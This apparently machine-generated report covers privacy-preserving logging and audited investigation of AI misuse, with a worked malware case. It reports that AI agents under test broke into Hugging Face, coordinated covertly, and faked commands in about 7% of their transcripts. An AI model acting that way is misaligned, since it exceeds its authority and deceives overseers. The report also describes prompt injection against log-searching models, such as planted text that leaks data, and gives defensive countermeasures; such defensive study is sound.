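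A program that withholds a record's text can still reveal private details through its answers. Suppose an analyst wants to know which of 20 illnesses a customer has mentioned. If the program reports whether a record contains any word from a list, the analyst can halve the possibilities with each question and needs at most five. The key service should therefore count repeated questions about the same records as reading them.

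Staff and auditors may later disagree about what the program did. Bicakci (2026), in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, proposes a signed record that would also work here. For each evaluation, the enclave signs the output, the time, measurements of the model and its instructions, and hashes of the original document and the cleaned-up version that the model read. An auditor can then confirm that the laboratory used the approved model on the unaltered record. Bicakci stresses that attestation does not show that the model judged correctly.

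### AI services that keep no readable log

Some providers avoid the problem by keeping nothing to investigate. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes servers that delete a user's data as soon as they return the answer. The servers have no general-purpose logging and no remote login. Only logs and metrics whose format Apple has specified and audited in advance can leave the machine. The servers also generate new random keys for the data volume at each restart, so anything a fault left on the disk becomes unreadable.

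WhatsApp's Private Processing, which handles AI requests about private messages, works in a similar way. Meta promises in *Building Private Processing for AI Tools on WhatsApp* (2025) that nobody, including Meta and WhatsApp, can access the messages. Under the rules in Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp Overview*, logs may leave the enclave only through controlled channels and may not contain private data. The filters that enforce this are part of the attested software, so an engineer cannot loosen them without changing the hash. Outside the enclave, Meta records new processes, kernel changes, hardware activity, network connections and logins on the host. Those records help staff detect an attack on the machine but contain nothing about what a user asked.

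Microsoft's Azure confidential inference service runs a language model inside an Intel TDX virtual machine. According to Bicakci, the service publishes an attestation policy that specifies the approved model, runtime and system prompt.

Outsiders can check logging in these services better than in most others. Apple promises to publish every production software image within 90 days, and its *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes tools for inspecting and running the images. NCC Group (2025), a security company, reviewed WhatsApp's message summary feature for Meta, and its assessment covered logs and metrics inside the virtual machines.

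The designs give the provider few ways to deal with abuse. Both services use credentials that show a request is legitimate without showing who sent it, and a relay run by another company can hide the sender's network address. The provider can limit how many requests a credential allows, but it cannot link two harmful requests to the same person. It can also check answers inside the enclave. NCC Group's review covered an "Output Guard" model, which suggests that WhatsApp does this. If the guard misses a harmful answer, the provider cannot find it later with a better guard, because no record remains.

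### Whether the provider should be able to read conversations

Knodel and colleagues argue that a service that advertises end-to-end encryption may use a message only to fulfil the sender's request. Their standard covers anything derived from a message, so a "fraud" label would violate it even if no employee reads the text. They also want AI features in such services to be off by default. Apple argues on more practical grounds that outsiders generally cannot verify a provider's promise not to log, and that a software update can start recording sensitive data by mistake.

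Those who want misuse investigated reply that some of it becomes visible only afterwards and across many conversations, as with the spam network. Private messaging services usually rely on recipients to report abuse. ProPublica's *How Facebook Undermines Privacy Protections for Its 2 Billion WhatsApp Users* reports that WhatsApp acknowledged having contractors review messages to remove the worst abusers. The contractors can read these messages despite the encryption because recipients send copies when they report them. This does not work for chatbots, because a person who asks one for help with a crime is the only human in the conversation and will not report it.

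The disagreement depends partly on what the model can do. A service that summarises messages gives a criminal little help, so an unreadable log does little harm, while a leaked one does a lot. An unreadable log does more harm when the service runs a frontier model that can write working malware. In the cases Tamkin and colleagues describe, retained conversations helped Anthropic find abuse, but staff may not have needed ordinary access to them. An enclave could have grouped the conversations in the same way and revealed only the suspicious accounts.

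An enclave that names accounts would still fail Knodel and colleagues' test, because it selects accounts by their messages, so the names are derived from those messages. The laboratory should not describe this system as end-to-end encryption. But if the laboratory published the program's hash in a public log, users could see when the rules for naming an account changed. For general-purpose frontier models, this compromise seems better than keeping a log that many employees can open or keeping no log.

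### What outside investigators needed after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) lists the records and access that three outside researchers used to reconstruct the agents' behaviour.

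Investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices and interviewed nine of its researchers. They had about 1,300 transcripts of AI agents' unedited reasoning, most of them very long, and 1.2 million entries from a package store that the agents had turned into a message board. This was too much to read themselves, so they used about $400,000 of computing credit to have AI agents analyse the text, and found the agents doing the analysis often unreliable.

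A keyword index prepared before the attack would not have been enough. OpenAI first selected about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of known steps in the intrusion. The researchers considered this set incomplete, and OpenAI later searched for the message board's address and found 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set. Nobody could have known before the incident that this address would matter, so investigators need to be able to scan the full text of a log as well as search fields chosen in advance.

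The researchers also needed two independent sets of records, the board's messages and the agents' transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random, looked for the transcripts in which agents had written them, and estimated that the agents in their set were responsible for well over 95% of the board's relevant activity. They needed to compare the two sources because agents had faked the commands shown in about 7% of the transcripts examined. The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions, so the team had to reconstruct them.

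The researchers could request data but not query OpenAI's systems directly, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They also could not run the main model involved because OpenAI had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" it. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists METR's requirements for a thorough inquiry, which include the ability to run the models, complete transcripts or environments, staff interviews and classifiers run over the training data. A laboratory that restricts a model after an incident should make sure approved investigators can still run it under supervision.

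### One case from alert to closure

Suppose an AI laboratory's classifier marks six of a customer's records as "malware". The alert gives the account number, 5512, and the time of each record, but not the text.

1. **Opening the case.** The analyst writes down the question: did this customer build working malware, and did anyone else take part? The case covers 14 days, permits at most 100 decrypted records and expires after a week. The key service places a hold on the account's private key, so the customer cannot destroy the evidence by deleting the account.
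2. **Narrow search.** The key service issues search tokens for "user:5512", one for each of 300 machines on each of 14 days. An isolated workspace copies the 14 daily indexes, which takes three minutes at 10 gigabits per second, and looks up the account itself. It finds 212 records. The analyst sees only their numbers, sessions and times.
3. **Second approval.** The analyst asks to read the two sessions that contain the six marked records, 38 records in all. The approver works for another team and sees the question, the alert and the list. Both people sign the list with their physical security keys, and the key service checks both signatures.
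4. **Decryption.** The workspace is a confidential virtual machine with no route to the internet. It copies the two full days on which the sessions took place. After it attests, the key service sends it 38 record keys and two session keys. The analyst reads the records on a screen that does not allow copying.
5. **Widening the search.** The customer was improving a program that encrypts victims' files, and mentions a partner who uses a file called "frostlock.cfg". The software does not index words in prompts, so the analyst requests a scan of the same two days. This needs its own approval because the program will read everyone's text. It finds the name in nine records from one other account. The approver lets the analyst read the whole session, another 17 records.
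6. **Export.** The analyst's report may contain up to five quotations of 300 characters each. The approver reads it before it leaves the workspace.
7. **Closure.** The laboratory bans both accounts. The workspace encrypts the 55 records again under a case key with its own deletion date, then erases everything else. The key service lifts the hold. If the analyst had forgotten to close the case, the workspace would have shut down and lost its keys after a week anyway.

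Before the key service releases any key, it writes an entry that records the case, the people, the search term and the records. It encrypts these entries under the security key that customers' deletion requests do not affect. The entries form a hash chain, and every hour the service sends the latest chain value to an outside auditor, so an administrator can't later remove an entry unnoticed.

### Attacking the procedure

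A thief who steals an analyst's password still lacks the physical key needed to log in. But a thief who has taken over the analyst's computer can wait for the analyst to log in and then read whatever the open case allows, which here is 55 records, or about 110 KB, from a log that grows by 100 GB a day. The thief can also submit new requests in the analyst's name, so the approver should phone the analyst about any request that did not start with an alert. The search before the second approval also reveals when a customer was active, so the laboratory should limit how many accounts an analyst can look up in a day.

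A curious insider, such as an analyst who wants to read a former partner's conversations, has a real account and can invent a plausible reason. Misuse is harder if each search requires an alert or complaint that another system recorded, and if the approver is assigned at random so the analyst cannot choose a friend. Reviewers should also re-examine closed cases. If they check a random 10% and the analyst makes ten improper searches in a year, they have a 65% chance of checking at least one of them. Checking 20% raises the chance to 89%. The analyst can still photograph the screen, so limiting how many records are decrypted matters more than blocking copying.

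Even a compromised log server would have learned only which days the investigators were examining, because the workspace copied complete indexes and complete days of records. A suspect who saw this and was active on just those two days might still infer that they were under investigation. The server could also leave out records or index entries, but the workspace can detect this if the logging machines publish a hash of each finished daily index along with the chain values for the records. Copying two weeks of records takes about 19 minutes, but copying whole days would be too slow for an inquiry covering a year.

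**Hostile text in the log.** If a language model searches the logs, a customer can write text meant to make it report the account as harmless or reveal somebody else's data. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026), in *CLIOPATRA*, tested the second attack on a local copy of Clio. They planted conversations in a collection that contained an artificial medical chat. Knowing only the target's age, gender and one symptom, they recovered the medical history in up to 65% of cases, with almost no wrong answers. The model that checked the summaries for private information failed to detect major leaks. The attack succeeded less often as the collection grew.

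According to Anthropic's appendix, planting conversations is possible but impractical, because an outsider would not know the study's question or dates. The conversations would also have to be selected in random sampling and pass a manual review. An audit team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users in the published results and failed. Annamalai and colleagues object that the audit did not consider attackers who learn of a study from the researchers.

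Sampling protects against the attack if the sample is small, but a safety search that covers every record has no such protection. If the laboratory sampled 250,000 of a month's 150 million conversations, each would have a one in 600 chance of inclusion. An attacker who wanted 50 planted conversations in the sample would have to send about 30,000.

The laboratory can design the tool to limit the damage. The model should read one account at a time, so that it cannot reach other customers' text, and choose its answers from a fixed list of categories. It should have no way to request keys. The tool should record any text that looks like an instruction in the case file, as in Bicakci's design, where the screening software records what it found instead of silently removing it. A customer could still persuade the model to overlook an account, so staff should read a random sample of the records it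 judged harmless, with the same approval they need for any others. If a sample of 50 contains no mistakes, the model could still have misjudged up to about 6% of the records it called harmless (at 95% confidence).

### What an assessor can measure

Most of the evidence is in the key service's own record, which an assessor can examine without reading any customer's words. For the invented case, it would show:

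| Measure | This case | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Records that people decrypted | 55 | Routine cases that always reach the limit |
| Key releases without a matching case | 0 | Any at all |
| Time the approver took | 11 minutes | Approvals within seconds |
| Text exported | Under 1,500 characters | Whole sessions leaving the workspace |
| Time until the keys expired | Under 7 days | Repeated extensions |

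The assessor should compare the number of keys the service released with the number of records the workspaces opened. The two systems count separately, so a difference means that somebody obtained a key outside the procedure or that one system's count is incomplete.

The assessor can check that the system blocks attempts to submit a request with only one signature, add a record to the list after both people have signed, use a token from an expired case or reach the internet from the workspace. To test the approvers, the assessor can submit 20 requests with inadequate reasons among the usual ones. Even if the approvers refuse all 20, they might still accept as many as 14% of such requests (at 95% confidence), so the test needs repeating.

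Counting the records people read in each case can mislead, because a team can split one large inquiry into several small ones, but a monthly total corrects for this. If the laboratory handled 400 cases like this one in a month, with 55 records read in each, its staff would read 22,000 of 1.5 billion records, or about 0.0015%. The assessor should also ask how many records programs processed, since the scan for "frostlock.cfg" in this case decrypted about 100 million.
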